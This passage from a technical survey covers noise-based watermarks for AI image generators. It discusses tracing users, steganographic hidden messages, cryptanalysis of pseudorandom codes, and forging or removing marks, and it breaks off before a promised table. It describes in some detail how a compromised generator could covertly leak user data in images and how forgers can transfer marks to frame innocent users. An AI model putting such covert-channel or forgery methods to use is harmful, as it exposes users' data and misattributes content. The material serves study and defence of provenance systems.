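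$$c'=q\,a+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(c-s\,a)$$

After scrambling, a bit of 0 sets $q=0$, and a bit of 1 sets $q$ to $+\sqrt5$ or $-\sqrt5$, whichever is nearer to $s$. Shrinking the rest of the set keeps the average squared length at 4, as in ordinary noise. The detector reads the bit by checking whether the extent along $a$ is above or below $\sqrt5/2$.

Unlike Gaussian Shading, WaveMark leaves a fixed gap between its two values, so a small error does not change the bit. In tests on 100 images per attack, WaveMark kept about 88% of its bits under two recent removal attacks, compared with at most 75% for six rival designs. Another attack treats the image as a video frame and predicts the next frame. It reduced WaveMark's figure to 54%, which is close to guessing, but it also changes the picture substantially.

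The fixed values make WaveMark easy to recognise in the noise itself. An ordinary set of four numbers almost never has a component of exactly 0 or $\sqrt5$ along one of the few possible directions, but nearly two thousand sets in WaveMark's noise do. An auditor who has only the images cannot check for these exact values, because inversion recovers them only approximately.

Cao and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model that uses a transformer instead of the older kind of denoising network. WaveMark's detector read between 99.8% and 100% of the bits from its untouched images, so writing into the noise is not limited to the older models that most of this research uses.

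Better inversion can also improve detection for every design. *PGID* (Duong, Lei and Lau, 2026) repeatedly inverts an image part of the way and then denoises it for slightly more steps than it inverted. The paper tests this procedure on Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, PRC and a fourth design against an attack that pushes the recovered noise away from the key. After the attack, ordinary inversion found almost no marks from Gaussian Shading or PRC, while the new procedure found at least 97% for every design. A mark that seems to be gone may therefore become readable again with better inversion.

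### Marks that lead back to a user

These methods don't require the user's cooperation. In the setting Yang and colleagues describe, the provider assigns each user a message and writes it into every image that user generates. If someone later finds an image objectionable, the provider reads the message and looks up the account.

WaveMark ties the mark more closely to the user's account. Each user supplies a personal key and a message, and the provider keeps an authenticated record linking both to the account. To check an image, a verifier extracts the message with that user's key and compares it with the registered one. Users know about the mark because they supply the key, but a provider that draws the noise could create the key and message itself without telling anyone.

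A user who had not been told about the mark would see a normal picture and find no metadata to delete. If they posted it under a pseudonym, the provider could still identify its origin, and could also establish that two pseudonyms belong to the same account. Ordinary editing gives little protection, since WaveMark's detector read 99.9% of the bits after JPEG compression and 99.8% after a crop that removed half the picture. Qian and colleagues warn that robust, imperceptible marks could be used for covert tagging and "surveillance-like tracking", and they recommend that providers disclose them.

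A provider also risks naming the wrong person. Cao and colleagues accept a match when 46 of the 64 bits agree, which happens by chance with a probability of about 0.03%. That threshold is reasonable for testing one suspected account, but a provider that tested an unmarked image against a million accounts should expect about 309 false matches. To keep the chance of any false match below one in a million, it would have to require 59 matching bits, or 92%, which is more than WaveMark retained on average under the two recent removal attacks.

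### Secret messages between two people

The same encoding can be used for steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking content. The sender takes the place of the provider, encodes a message in the signs of the noise, generates a harmless picture and posts it in public. A recipient with the same model and key can invert the picture and decode the message, while anyone else sees only a generated image.

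Christ and Gunn present steganography as the second application of their codes, after watermarks for text. They say their scheme is the first of its kind to combine a proof of secrecy with any tolerance of errors. This tolerance is useful because websites often recompress uploaded pictures. The scheme is also stateless, so the sender and receiver don't have to track how many messages they have exchanged.

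Christ and Gunn also describe codes with a public encoding key, which anyone can use to write a message that only the holder of the decoding key can detect or read. In principle, a person could publish the encoding key and receive hidden messages from strangers.

Steganography needs stronger secrecy than watermarking, because a secret channel fails as soon as an observer can tell which pictures carry messages, while a watermark can still work when people know it exists. Gunn and colleagues say that their image watermark, in its current form, is not secure enough for steganography. Seven-term checks would make it more secure, but it would then tolerate fewer of the errors that a website's compression introduces.

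The sender doesn't have to be the person who posts the picture. A compromised image program could encode a few hundred bits about its user, such as an account number or part of an earlier prompt, in every picture it makes. The user would unknowingly publish this information with the pictures, and whoever held the key could collect it from the public web without contacting the user's computer.

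## How to tell whether images carry a hidden mark without the key

Someone who suspects that an image generator marks its images usually has the images but not the key. Their chances of finding out depend on how the generator builds its initial noise, and on whether they can also get many more images, the model itself, or the part of the key used to write marks.

### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers define undetectability as a game between a tester and a provider. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) describes a single-sample version. The provider secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to give the tester a marked block of noise or an ordinary one. The tester, who has no key, guesses which it is. Random guessing is right half the time, and the mark counts as hidden if no efficient tester can beat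 that by more than a negligible margin.

In the second version, the tester receives a large collection of labelled examples, half marked with one key and half ordinary, before judging a new block. This is much harder for the provider to defend against, because the tester can look for anything the marked examples have in common.

Auditors rarely get labelled examples. Their situation is closer to the definition Gunn and colleagues use, in which the tester can only send prompts to a service that marks either every image or none. An auditor who also has the plain model can label the service's images "marked" and their own "unmarked", train a classifier on some of each, and test it on the rest. If the service adds no mark and otherwise works the same way, accuracy stays near 50%. But a classifier will also pick up a different sampler, file format or model version, so high accuracy proves only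 that the two sets differ.

### One image or many under the same key

A guarantee that a mark is undetectable in one image can be almost useless when a tester has two. Gunn and colleagues mention an extreme case, a generator that fixes its randomness so each prompt has only one possible output. Any single output looks ordinary, but a tester who repeats a prompt will immediately notice that the output is the same.

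The proof for Gaussian Shading, which hides an encrypted message in the signs of the noise, has this weakness. Yang and colleagues argue that an efficient test for marked images could also distinguish the output of the cipher, ChaCha20, from truly random bits, which nobody knows how to do. The argument is valid, but it only compares one marked image with one ordinary image.

In *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to many images and identified the condition it needs. A stream cipher computes its keystream from a secret key and a nonce, a number that should be used only once. If every image gets a new nonce, the keystreams look unrelated, and the mark stays hidden no matter how many images a tester can feasibly collect. If the provider reuses both the key and the nonce, a tester needs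 only one earlier image with the same message for comparison.

Inversion errors give the provider little protection. If inversion gets 30% of the signs wrong in each of two images, independently, the two recovered patterns agree at any position with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. They would then agree at about 9,500 of 16,384 positions, which is about 20 standard deviations above the 8,192 expected by chance (the standard deviation is 64). Giving each user a different message doesn't help much either, because comparing two users' patterns cancels the shared keystream and leaves the difference between their messages, which repeats 64 times across the latent.

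Providers have a practical reason to reuse nonces. If each image gets a new nonce, the provider has to store every nonce and try each one when it checks a picture. It can't write the nonce into the noise in readable form, because the repetition needed to survive inversion would create a visible pattern. PRC and *Gaussian Shading++* avoid this problem by carrying the fresh randomness in a pseudorandom code, which survives errors. Lee and Chang therefore list the original Gaussian Shading under the one-sample guarantee and these two designs under the many-sample guarantee.

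Knowing which watermark a provider uses is therefore not enough to tell whether an outsider can find it. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that several studies tested Gaussian Shading with the same key and nonce throughout, although Gaussian Shading's public code does not work that way. An auditor should ask the provider how it manages its nonces.

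### Measuring variety and quality

Reused signs can also be detected without inversion, because they make the images too alike. Researchers usually measure similarity with LPIPS, which passes two images through a trained image network and averages the weighted squared differences between the network's internal responses. Gunn and colleagues made 100 images for each of ten prompts and averaged the score over all 4,950 pairs per prompt.

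FID compares two whole collections. It takes a set of features from each picture, fits a Gaussian distribution to each collection, and measures the distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary together. The first term grows when the average features change, and the second when their spread does. A watermark can therefore raise FID even if each image looks fine on its own.

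The table gives the results of Gunn's group, with one fixed key for each design.

| Design | FID, photo captions | FID, user prompts | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 76.4 | 63.5 | 0.757 |
| Tree-Ring | 77.3 | 68.7 | 0.741 |
| Gaussian Shading | 77.9 | 69.9 | 0.650 |
| PRC | 76.6 | 63.7 | 0.759 |

PRC's scores differ from those of unmarked images by about as much as the measurements normally vary. The other two designs do worse on every measure, though only slightly on FID for photo captions.

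For the user prompts, unmarked images had an FID of 63.5, even though the reference collection was 8,000 unmarked images from the same model. The score was this far from 0 largely because FID overstates the distance when the sample is small, and the group had made only 500 unmarked images per set of prompts. An auditor therefore can't conclude anything from a single FID and needs a control group of unmarked images, made from the same prompts and equal in number to the images being tested.

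Thietke and colleagues tested Gaussian Shading with a new nonce for each image and with a reused nonce. With new nonces, LPIPS was 0.627, compared with 0.630 for unmarked images, and FID hardly changed. With a reused nonce, LPIPS fell to 0.547 and FID rose from 66.7 to 69.0. The loss therefore comes from reusing the nonce rather than from the design, and Gaussian Shading would pass these tests if each image had a new nonce.

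If images pass tests run without the key, that is only weak evidence that they carry no mark, because a mark that is undetectable without the key leaves all the test scores unchanged. For the same reason, such a mark can't shift what the images show on average.

### Training a classifier

A classifier can look for patterns that nobody thought to measure. Gunn and colleagues trained ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network, on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images for each watermark design. On new images, it perfectly detected every watermark they tried except PRC. For PRC, it slowly reached full accuracy on the training images but stayed at 50% on new ones, so it had memorised the pictures without learning the mark. Several other networks also failed to detect PRC.

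The group then switched each of the other designs at random between several keys. Even with ten keys, the network soon did much better than chance, so a provider gains little by switching between a few keys.

*T2SMark* (2025), which proposes another noise watermark, repeated the experiment with 8,000 images of each kind and a test set of 500 each. The network was right 97.1% of the time for Tree-Ring, 99.4% for Gaussian Shading with a fixed key, 57.8% for T2SMark and 53.2% for PRC. The paper concludes that PRC is "not entirely immune to detection". That seems too strong, because the accuracy of blind guessing on 1,000 test images has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, which puts 53.2% only two standard deviations above chance.

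Still, a small advantage would matter to an auditor, who can collect many images from the service being judged. If the true accuracy were 53.2%, about 6,100 new test images would put the result five standard deviations above chance. Neither group tested PRC on that many images.

A network's failure to learn to detect a mark also doesn't rule one out. In a three-term parity check, any one sign looks random, as do nearly all pairs, and only the right three together carry information. There are over 700 billion ways to choose three positions out of 16,384. Networks learn by gradually improving on partial clues, and here there are hardly any.

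### Finding the parity checks with the encoding key

Someone who knows how the code works can do far better than a classifier, as Tianrui Wang and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. PRC belongs to the low-density parity-check (LDPC) family of codes, which use sparse checks. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the encoding key, which a provider can publish in the public-key form of these codes.

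The public encoding key has one row of bits for each position in the latent. The row determines which input bits the encoder adds together, with $1+1=0$, to get the bit at that position. A check on three positions exists because their three rows add up to zero. The secret list of checks is therefore implicit in the public key, and its secrecy depends on how long it takes to find rows that cancel.

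Trying every group of three would take about $2^{39}$ steps. Wang and colleagues instead split the positions into two halves, add pairs of rows from one half, and look in the other half for a row equal to one of the sums. Each match gives them a check. They need only a few checks, so they can use a small sample of the possible sums, and they estimate that the search takes about $2^{22}$, or four million, operations.

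They tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 128 keys. For each key, they made 16 marked and 16 unmarked images, then recovered the signs by inversion without the prompt. When the checks had three terms, the attack found an average of 5.8 per key and detected 93% of the marked codewords recovered from images, with no false alarms.

Six checks out of nearly 15,800 are too few to detect a mark in a single image, so the method combines results from several images made with the same key. With all 16 images, it has about 93 results. At the measured error rate of 7.4%, about 81% of these checks should hold in marked images, compared with 50% in unmarked ones. The attack reports a mark when at least 75% hold. A rough calculation from these figures predicts detection about 93% of the time, in line with the experiment.

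Their second attack uses a flaw in how the original program generates keys. The program defines each new position by picking earlier ones, and it sometimes picks the same earlier positions for two new ones. Those two then have identical rows, so their signs either always agree or always disagree, apart from random errors. Wang's group calls a key with such duplicates weak. With three-term checks, practically every key was weak, with about 15 duplicated rows on average. Comparing the signs at those positions detected 96% of the marked codewords, again with no false alarms.

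Both attacks did much worse when each check had one more term. The first found usable checks for 79% of the keys. For those keys, it detected 66% of marked codewords and raised false alarms on 4% of unmarked ones, so it detected only about half of the marked codewords across all keys. The second detected every marked codeword when the key was weak, but only 2.3% of the keys were weak.

The table below compares the estimated work with and without the encoding key. The third column gives the estimate for the simple search that Gunn's group described, which needs only images from the service. The two columns count somewhat different operations, so small differences between them mean little.

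| Terms per check | Steps with the encoding key | Steps without it | Estimated share of weak keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{28}$ | 99% |
| 4 | $2^{28}$ | $2^{42}$ | 0.4% |
| 5 | $2^{34}$ | $2^{56}$ | 1 in 107,000 |
| 6 | $2^{40}$ | $2^{70}$ | 1 in 31 million |
| 7 | $2^{45}$ | $2^{84}$ | 1 in 6.6 billion |

Wang's group ran the image attacks only for checks with three and four terms. At seven terms, $2^{45}$ operations would take about half a day at a billion per second, but by the group's formula the attacker would also have to store and match lists of more than 60 billion sums. Longer checks also fail more often after inversion, so the attacker would need more images. The seven-term attack looks feasible for a well-equipped laboratory, though nobody has demonstrated it on images.

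An attacker doesn't need the provider's exact model. When the group inverted the images with networks from Stable Diffusion 2.0, the first attack still detected 95% of the marks. With the older version 1.5, the first attack detected 61% and the weak-key attack detected 95%.

Weak keys are fairly easy to avoid. The group's proposed revision of the key generation procedure first picks the secret checks at random from all positions, then computes a matching encoding key by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. The chance of duplicated rows is then negligible. Computation grows with $n^3$ instead of $n^2$, but a provider generates a key only once.

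Anyone can still search for rows that cancel under the revised procedure, and only longer checks and longer blocks of noise make that search harder. The group estimates that 128-bit security, a common standard in cryptography, would require roughly 15-term checks in a block of about a million numbers, while SDXL uses 65,536. The group also found that the encoding key helps an attacker remove the mark from most images with limited changes to the picture.

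### What survives if the encoding key stays secret

Both attacks, as described, need the rows of the encoding key to start, and a provider that marks its own images does not have to publish that key. According to the abstract of the cryptanalysis, the security claims for these codes fail across all practical settings, but this is best read as applying to an attacker who has the key.

Secrecy helps a lot with seven-term checks but little with three-term ones. Gunn and colleagues describe a search that guesses a group of positions and tests whether the product of their signs comes out the same way too often across the service's images. They did not try to speed this up and expect that faster methods may exist. They warn that undetectability "is not guaranteed against motivated adversaries" for the settings in their experiments.

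Weak keys probably make the provider's mark even easier to detect. Wang's group found the duplicated rows in the encoding key, but an outsider could look for them in the recovered signs. A latent has about 134 million pairs of positions. At an error rate of 7.4%, a duplicated pair would agree (or disagree) in about 86% of images, and any other pair in about 50%. If the errors were independent, around a hundred images would be enough to distinguish the duplicated pairs from the rest. But inversion also leaves correlations between neighbouring positions, so the outsider would have to discard pairs that behave the same way in unmarked images. Neither group reports trying this.

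*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves a more general limit. It applies to codes in which part of the codeword is random and one further bit depends on that part in a way that tolerates errors, which includes several earlier codes. Every such code has a small hidden structure, involving a number of positions that grows only with $\log n$. A tester can find this structure in about $n^{\log n}$ steps, up to a constant in the exponent. That is more than any fixed power of $n$ but far less than trying all possible keys. The codes the paper proposes have a different form, so this attack does not apply to them.

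### Detection keys that work only on some images

So far the tester has had either no key or the key for writing marks. A provider may also want to give a regulator or a website a key for detecting them. With ordinary designs, the recipient can test any image the provider has made, including images they have no legitimate reason to check.

*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) limits each detection key to certain kinds of content. The provider generates a first draft of the output, and a classifier assigns it an attribute, such as "medicine". The program uses a master key and this attribute to compute a separate key for a pseudorandom code. It then generates the output again, using a codeword from that code as the randomness. The recipient checks the output by classifying it, deriving the code's key and looking for the codeword.

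The recipient's key is a constrained key, which can compute the code's key only for permitted attributes. Without constrained keys, the provider would need a key for every combination of attributes, or $2^{50}$ keys for 50 yes-or-no attributes.

In this version of the game, the tester holds a restricted detection key, say for medical content, and has to distinguish a service that marks everything from one that marks only medical content. Undetectability means that no efficient tester can do so. The definition gives the tester only one restricted key, so it doesn't cover two recipients who combine their keys.

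Huang and colleagues tested the design on text from a small language model, with five subjects. They detected the mark in 86% to 98% of outputs using the right key. They also detected a mark in 14% to 33% of cases using keys for other subjects, which they attribute to false alarms in their implementation of the code. Rates that high would make the prototype unusable as evidence about a single text. They did not test whether outsiders could spot the marks. In principle, the construction also works for images, using inversion to recover the randomness, but the classifier would have to give the draft and the final image the same label.

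Under this design, an auditor can't rely on a detection key from the provider to learn which images are marked. If the key detects marks only on political images, the provider may be marking only those images, or it may be marking every image and have issued a key that works only on political ones.

### What an outsider can test

With images alone, an auditor can still catch a provider that reuses its noise. The simplest check is to send one prompt many times and look for objects that keep appearing in the same place. LPIPS can measure the similarity more precisely, but the auditor needs a baseline and can't generate unmarked images without the model. Images from a second account can serve as that baseline. If the provider gives each account its own fixed pattern, images from the same account should resemble each other more than images from different accounts do. A classifier can also learn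 this kind of difference. In experiments by Gunn and colleagues, one trained on images from two keys could tell the keys apart for every design except PRC. However, comparing accounts would not detect a provider that uses one pattern for all of them.

An auditor who has the model's weights, or those of a close relative, can invert images and generate unmarked ones for comparison. Averaging the recovered noise across images is then a strong test. Across 100 images, independent noise averages about 0 at each position, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian Shading pattern with fixed signs would leave an average of roughly 0.3 or more in magnitude, even if inversion got 30% of the signs wrong. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) used averaging to extract Tree-Ring's pattern without the key, and found a similar ripple in the images themselves, before any inversion. Averaging finds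 nothing if the signs change from image to image, as they do in PRC or in Gaussian Shading with a new nonce for each image. If PRC uses three-term checks, an auditor could search for the checks instead, but would need many more images and a good deal of computing.

If the provider publishes its encoding key, the auditor can check the key before looking at any images. Duplicated rows take seconds to find and show that the provider used the flawed key generation. If the key uses three- or four-term checks, the auditor can then search for sets of rows that cancel and test the service's images against them. A positive result shows that the service marks images with that key, but after a negative result the service could still be using an unpublished key.

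## How far to trust a mark found in an image

A detector reports a mark when the noise recovered from a picture matches a key. People usually want to know whether the provider's model made the picture, and for whom, but a match doesn't prove either. An unrelated picture may match the key by chance, at the false positive rate, or someone may have copied the mark from a genuine picture into another one. Such forgery is the more serious problem because a stricter threshold does little to stop it.

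### Why a mark can move to another picture

The same noise gives a different picture for every prompt, yet the detector inverts all of them with an empty prompt and has to find the same mark in each. Many different latents must therefore lead back to nearly the same noise. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, define the set of latents that pass for a key $k$ as

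$$Z(k)=\{z_0:\; d(\mathcal I(z_0),k)<\tau\}$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is inversion, $d$ measures how far the recovered noise is from the key, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Whether an image belongs to the set depends only on the noise recovered from it, so a photograph that never passed through the provider's model can belong. Making the mark robust enlarges the set, because compressed and blurred copies of marked images must also belong to it.

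To show that such a region exists, Jain's group collected 1,000 latents marked with one key and 1,000 unmarked ones. A flat boundary separated the two sets perfectly, but this is weak evidence because a flat boundary can separate almost any 2,000 points in 16,384 dimensions. There is better evidence from their next step, in which they moved an unmarked latent across the boundary and the detector then reported the mark.

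A forger also has to predict what noise inversion will recover from an image. Inversion needs no secret key, but it does use the provider's network, whose weights may be private. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* shows that private weights give little protection. In its tests, marks forged with one version of Stable Diffusion transferred almost perfectly to other versions. Marks also transferred well, though less so, between Stable Diffusion and two models that share its architecture but were trained from scratch on different pictures. Forgery worked better when the models' autoencoders were more similar, which suggests that networks trained to compress ordinary pictures end up with similar latents.

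### How well forgery works

The same paper tests two attacks that each need only one marked picture. Imprinting alters an existing picture, such as a real photograph, until its recovered noise resembles the marked picture's. Reprompting generates a new picture from the marked picture's recovered noise and a different prompt. *CSGuard* (2026) points out that reprompting requires neither the provider's model nor knowledge of the watermark design.

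The table shows how often the provider's detector accepted the forgeries. The forger always used Stable Diffusion 2.1. The false positive rate was one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading, imprinted | Gaussian Shading, reprompted | Tree-Ring, imprinted | Tree-Ring, reprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 89.6% |
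| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% | 96.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93.4% | 84% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 65.6% | 23% | 12.8% |

PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1 are transformers, a different architecture from the forger's model. Making several attempts per marked picture raised the reprompting rates on FLUX.1 to 88% and 35%. Whenever the detector accepted a forged Gaussian Shading mark, it also identified, out of 100,000 registered users, the one whose picture the forger had copied, so an innocent customer would have taken the blame.

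Imprinting damages the picture. PSNR, the usual measure, expresses the average pixel error in decibels, and a higher value means a closer copy. At the settings in the table, PSNR was about 20 dB, which means a typical error of 10% of the full brightness range. Small faces and lettering are damaged most. Lighter imprinting raised PSNR to about 22 dB, and the images still passed as marked with Gaussian Shading in 66% to 100% of cases. Reprompting avoids this damage because it generates a new picture.

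The attack by Jain and colleagues needs even less access. The forger has one marked picture and an image encoder similar to the provider's, but no denoising network. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, they forged Gaussian Shading in 97% to 100% of cases, RingID in all cases, WIND (the design from *Hidden in the Noise*) in 98% to 100%, and Tree-Ring in 79% to 94%. The smallest changes left a PSNR of 33 to 34 dB, or a typical error of about 2% of the pixel range. However, for every scheme except Gaussian Shading, they counted a forgery as successful if its p-value was below 0.05, a threshold that one unmarked picture in twenty would pass. The two models also belong to the same family, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with an unrelated encoder.

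A stricter threshold would not solve the problem of forged marks. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks*, forged pictures scored about as well as genuine ones that had undergone ordinary processing, such as added noise, so any threshold that excluded the forgeries would also have excluded many genuine pictures.

### Undetectable marks can still move

A forger can copy the whole block of noise without recognising the mark in it. The main strength of the PRC watermark and its parity checks is secrecy from outsiders, which gives no direct protection against this copying. In *SemBind*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reprompting to forge PRC marks from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and succeeded in 93% to 95% of cases, whether the forger used the same model or the older version 1.5. If the encoding key is published, a forger doesn't even need to copy the noise.

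PRC resists forgery much better when the forger's model is unrelated to the target model. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, 2026) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to forge PRC marks from four other models and succeeded in at most 2.4% of cases, compared with 97.4% when the models matched. They attribute this resistance to PRC's undetectability, but its low tolerance for errors seems a better explanation.

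A rough calculation supports this. For Gaussian Shading marks, Lee's group measured a mean squared difference between the original and recovered noise of 0.53 when the forger's model matched the provider's, and 1.24 when the provider used SDXL. Two unrelated blocks of noise would differ by 2. If the recovered numbers also have variance 1, a difference of $D$ means a correlation of $\rho=1-D/2$, and the share of flipped signs is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. By this estimate, 24% of signs flip with the matching model and 38% with SDXL.

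If the same error rates apply to PRC, the number of its three-term checks that hold should be about 18 standard deviations above chance in the first case but only 1.9 in the second, which is too few for detection. Gaussian Shading's detector still reads about 98% of the bits at the second error rate, 38%. The error tolerance that helps a mark survive careless handling also helps a forger whose inversion is poor.

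### Tying the mark to what the picture shows

SemBind makes the mark depend on the picture's meaning. A trained network, the masker, turns a picture into a 1,024-bit code. The codes of two pictures made from the same photo caption differ in about 73 bits on average, while those of pictures made from different captions differ in about 509, or about half. The provider generates an ordinary picture from the prompt and computes its code. It then spreads the code over the latent in a secret order and flips the sign of the marked noise wherever the code has a 1. The detector computes a code from the picture it receives and uses it to reverse the flips. If the picture's content has changed, the code changes too, so the detector flips the wrong signs and can't read the mark.

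Without SemBind, the detector accepted 84% to 100% of the forgeries in the setting below. With it, when the forger had the provider's own model, Zhang and colleagues measured these rates on 100 pictures each:

| Design with SemBind | Reprompted, user prompts | Reprompted, photo captions | Imprinted, user prompts | Imprinted, photo captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 54% | 14% | 2% | 8% |
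| Gaussian Shading | 60% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| PRC | 51% | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 43% | 25% | 49% | 59% |

The results for user prompts are probably weak because the masker learned mostly from photo captions, which made up 88% of its training data. Its codes for two different user prompts differ in only 429 bits, or 42%. Gaussian Shading tolerates nearly that many flipped signs, so many forgeries still pass. For PRC and Gaussian Shading++, SemBind applied the code to only half the positions to preserve robustness, which also weakens the protection. SemBind worked better against forgers with a different model. On FLUX.1, it cut accepted Gaussian Shading forgeries to 1% or less.

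*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in an independent test. With the owner's model, SemBind accepted up to 55.0% of imprinted forgeries and 46.2% of reprompted ones.

This protection requires the provider to generate every picture a second time, and it makes the mark somewhat less robust. It lowered average detection of PRC on user prompts from 99.5% to 94.0% across six kinds of ordinary distortion, and from 100% to 86% for blurring alone.

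Zhang's group also considered attackers who know the design. They trained five maskers on the same data with different random starting points, and the maskers' codes for the same picture disagreed in about half the bits, so a forger can't rebuild the secret masker just by training another one. They also pasted a harmless picture over another one. The combined image's code came close to the harmless picture's code only when the harmless picture covered about 90% of the other's width and height.

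These tests did not check whether a picture built to resemble the original according to a copied masker would also fool the secret one. It might, because all five maskers use the same frozen vision network and so may treat the same pictures as alike, even though they encode the result in different bits.

A related design, SEAL, ties the mark to a caption of the picture. In *Breaking Semantic-Aware Watermarks via LLM-Guided Coherence-Preserving Semantic Injection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered details while keeping the main subject, and SEAL still accepted 81% of the altered pictures. It had accepted 0% and 7% of the pictures altered by two earlier attacks, which did not try to preserve the meaning. A check on general meaning can therefore miss a small but important change, such as a different logo or face.

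### Looking for traces of the forger's model

Instead of changing the mark, Lee and colleagues look for errors that forgery leaves in the recovered noise. They model the forger as someone sending the marked noise through a lossy channel, and give a lower bound on the average squared error $D$:

$$D\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{irr}}+\sigma^2\,2^{-2(R-I_{\mathrm{pen}})}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $R$ is the information the forger carries over, in bits per number, and $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$ measures the mismatch between the two models. $I_{\mathrm{pen}}$ is a penalty that grows with the mismatch. As $R$ increases, the last term shrinks towards zero but $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$ remains, so a forger with the wrong model cannot copy the noise perfectly.

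The proof adds $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$ as a separate term in a simplified Gaussian model, so the floor is closer to an assumption than a derived result. The measurements are more convincing. For SDXL, the provider's own inversion gave an error of 0.43, compared with 1.24 through the forger's model.

Their detector measures the cosine between the recovered noise and the original marked noise. A second measure compares how the noise values vary together within small patches. The cosine separated reprompted forgeries from genuine pictures with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 (usually 1.00) when the models differed, and 0.92 to 0.98 when they matched. The patch measure was less reliable, and its AUC fell to 0.70 for PRC on Stable Diffusion 3.

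The method leaves generation unchanged, but the provider must store each block of original noise for comparison or be able to rebuild it from the key. Lee and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about the check and tries to strip the mark before adding it again. They did not run this attack, arguing that it would take too many resources and visibly damage the picture.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector at fixed thresholds against a forger who had the owner's model, and it did badly. The cosine measure flagged only 20% to 24% of reprompted forgeries but wrongly flagged 97% to 98% of blurred genuine pictures. The patch measure had a false alarm rate of at most 3.6%, but it caught at most 21.3% of the forgeries. Blurring, like forgery, moves the recovered noise away from the original, and a high AUC on clean pictures doesn't reflect this.

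Tripwire-WM uses the sizes of the noise values, which PRC does not set. The provider generates a draft, computes a short code for its content, and writes that code into the sizes without changing their distribution. A forger who copies the noise also copies the code, which does not match the forged picture. In tests on photo captions where the forger had the owner's model, the detector accepted no imprinted forgeries and at most 1.8% of reprompted ones, while accepting at least 99% of genuine pictures.

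Tripwire-WM also requires a second generation. Its threat model assumes the attacker has the full design and the image model's weights, but not the key or the network that computes the content code. As with SemBind, part of the protection depends on keeping a trained network secret, and no cryptographic proof covers that part.

### Recovering the original for comparison

In *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication*, Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026) store in the noise everything needed to regenerate the picture, rather than a fixed summary, which would leave something out. The message holds the compressed prompt, an 8-bit seed, 20 bits of decoding information and a 64-bit authentication tag computed from the rest of the message and a secret key. The verifier reads the message, checks the tag, regenerates the original picture and compares it with the one received.

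Text compresses well enough to make this practical. A language model predicts each next word, so the program needs to store only the information that the predictions don't supply. Photo captions compressed to an average of 73 bits and user prompts to 380, so a typical message containing a user prompt is about 470 bits long.

The tag prevents an attacker from inventing or altering a message. After $q$ attempts under one key, the chance that the attacker has got a false message accepted is at most $q/2^{64}$. If the service allows $2^{24}$ attempts, about 17 million, the chance is at most $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the whole design and bases each attempt on earlier answers.

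The tag does not prevent copying. After reprompting, Qiu and colleagues still recovered a valid message from 89% to 99% of the forgeries, so forgeries have to be caught by comparing them with the original. This is easy when the two pictures show different things, but for a subtle edit, a person or another program must decide which changes matter. The group describes the system as resistant to forgery by design, but gives no error rate for the comparison step.

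The system also rejects any genuine picture whose message it can't read. The most robust version recovered the message from at least 93% of pictures after compression, added noise, blurring or filtering, while the version based on Gaussian Shading recovered it from only 58% after one filter. After edits with GPT Image, recovery ranged from 64% to 76%.

Exact regeneration requires the same model, settings and numerical behaviour, so the provider has to keep old software. Anyone with the key and the model can read the user's prompt from a posted picture. An 8-bit seed allows only 256 underlying blocks of noise, which may make the mark easier for outsiders to notice.

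A provider can keep reference data outside the picture instead. *Dual-Guard* (2026) adds a second mark to the finished latent and stores a reference latent for each picture, which also lets it locate edited areas. Each reference latent takes up about 64 KB, so a billion pictures would need about 64 terabytes. *IRIS* (2026) avoids such records by deriving the mark from the content as the picture forms. *MetaSeal* (2025) embeds a digitally signed description of the content. In its tests, no attacker who tried to move the signature to a picture with similar content produced a readable code.

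### How often a detected mark is true

The value of a detected mark also depends on how common genuine and forged marks are among the pictures tested. Let $m$ be the share of pictures that the provider made and marked, $d$ the share of those that the detector recognises, $g$ the share that forgers made, $s$ the share of forgeries that pass, and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

$$\Pr[\text{genuine}\mid\text{mark found}]=\frac{m\,d}{m\,d+g\,s+(1-m-g)\,f}$$

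Suppose a provider made 1% of a million pictures taken from a website, and the detector recognises 95% of those it made. In every row of the table except the first, forgers made another 0.1% of the million.

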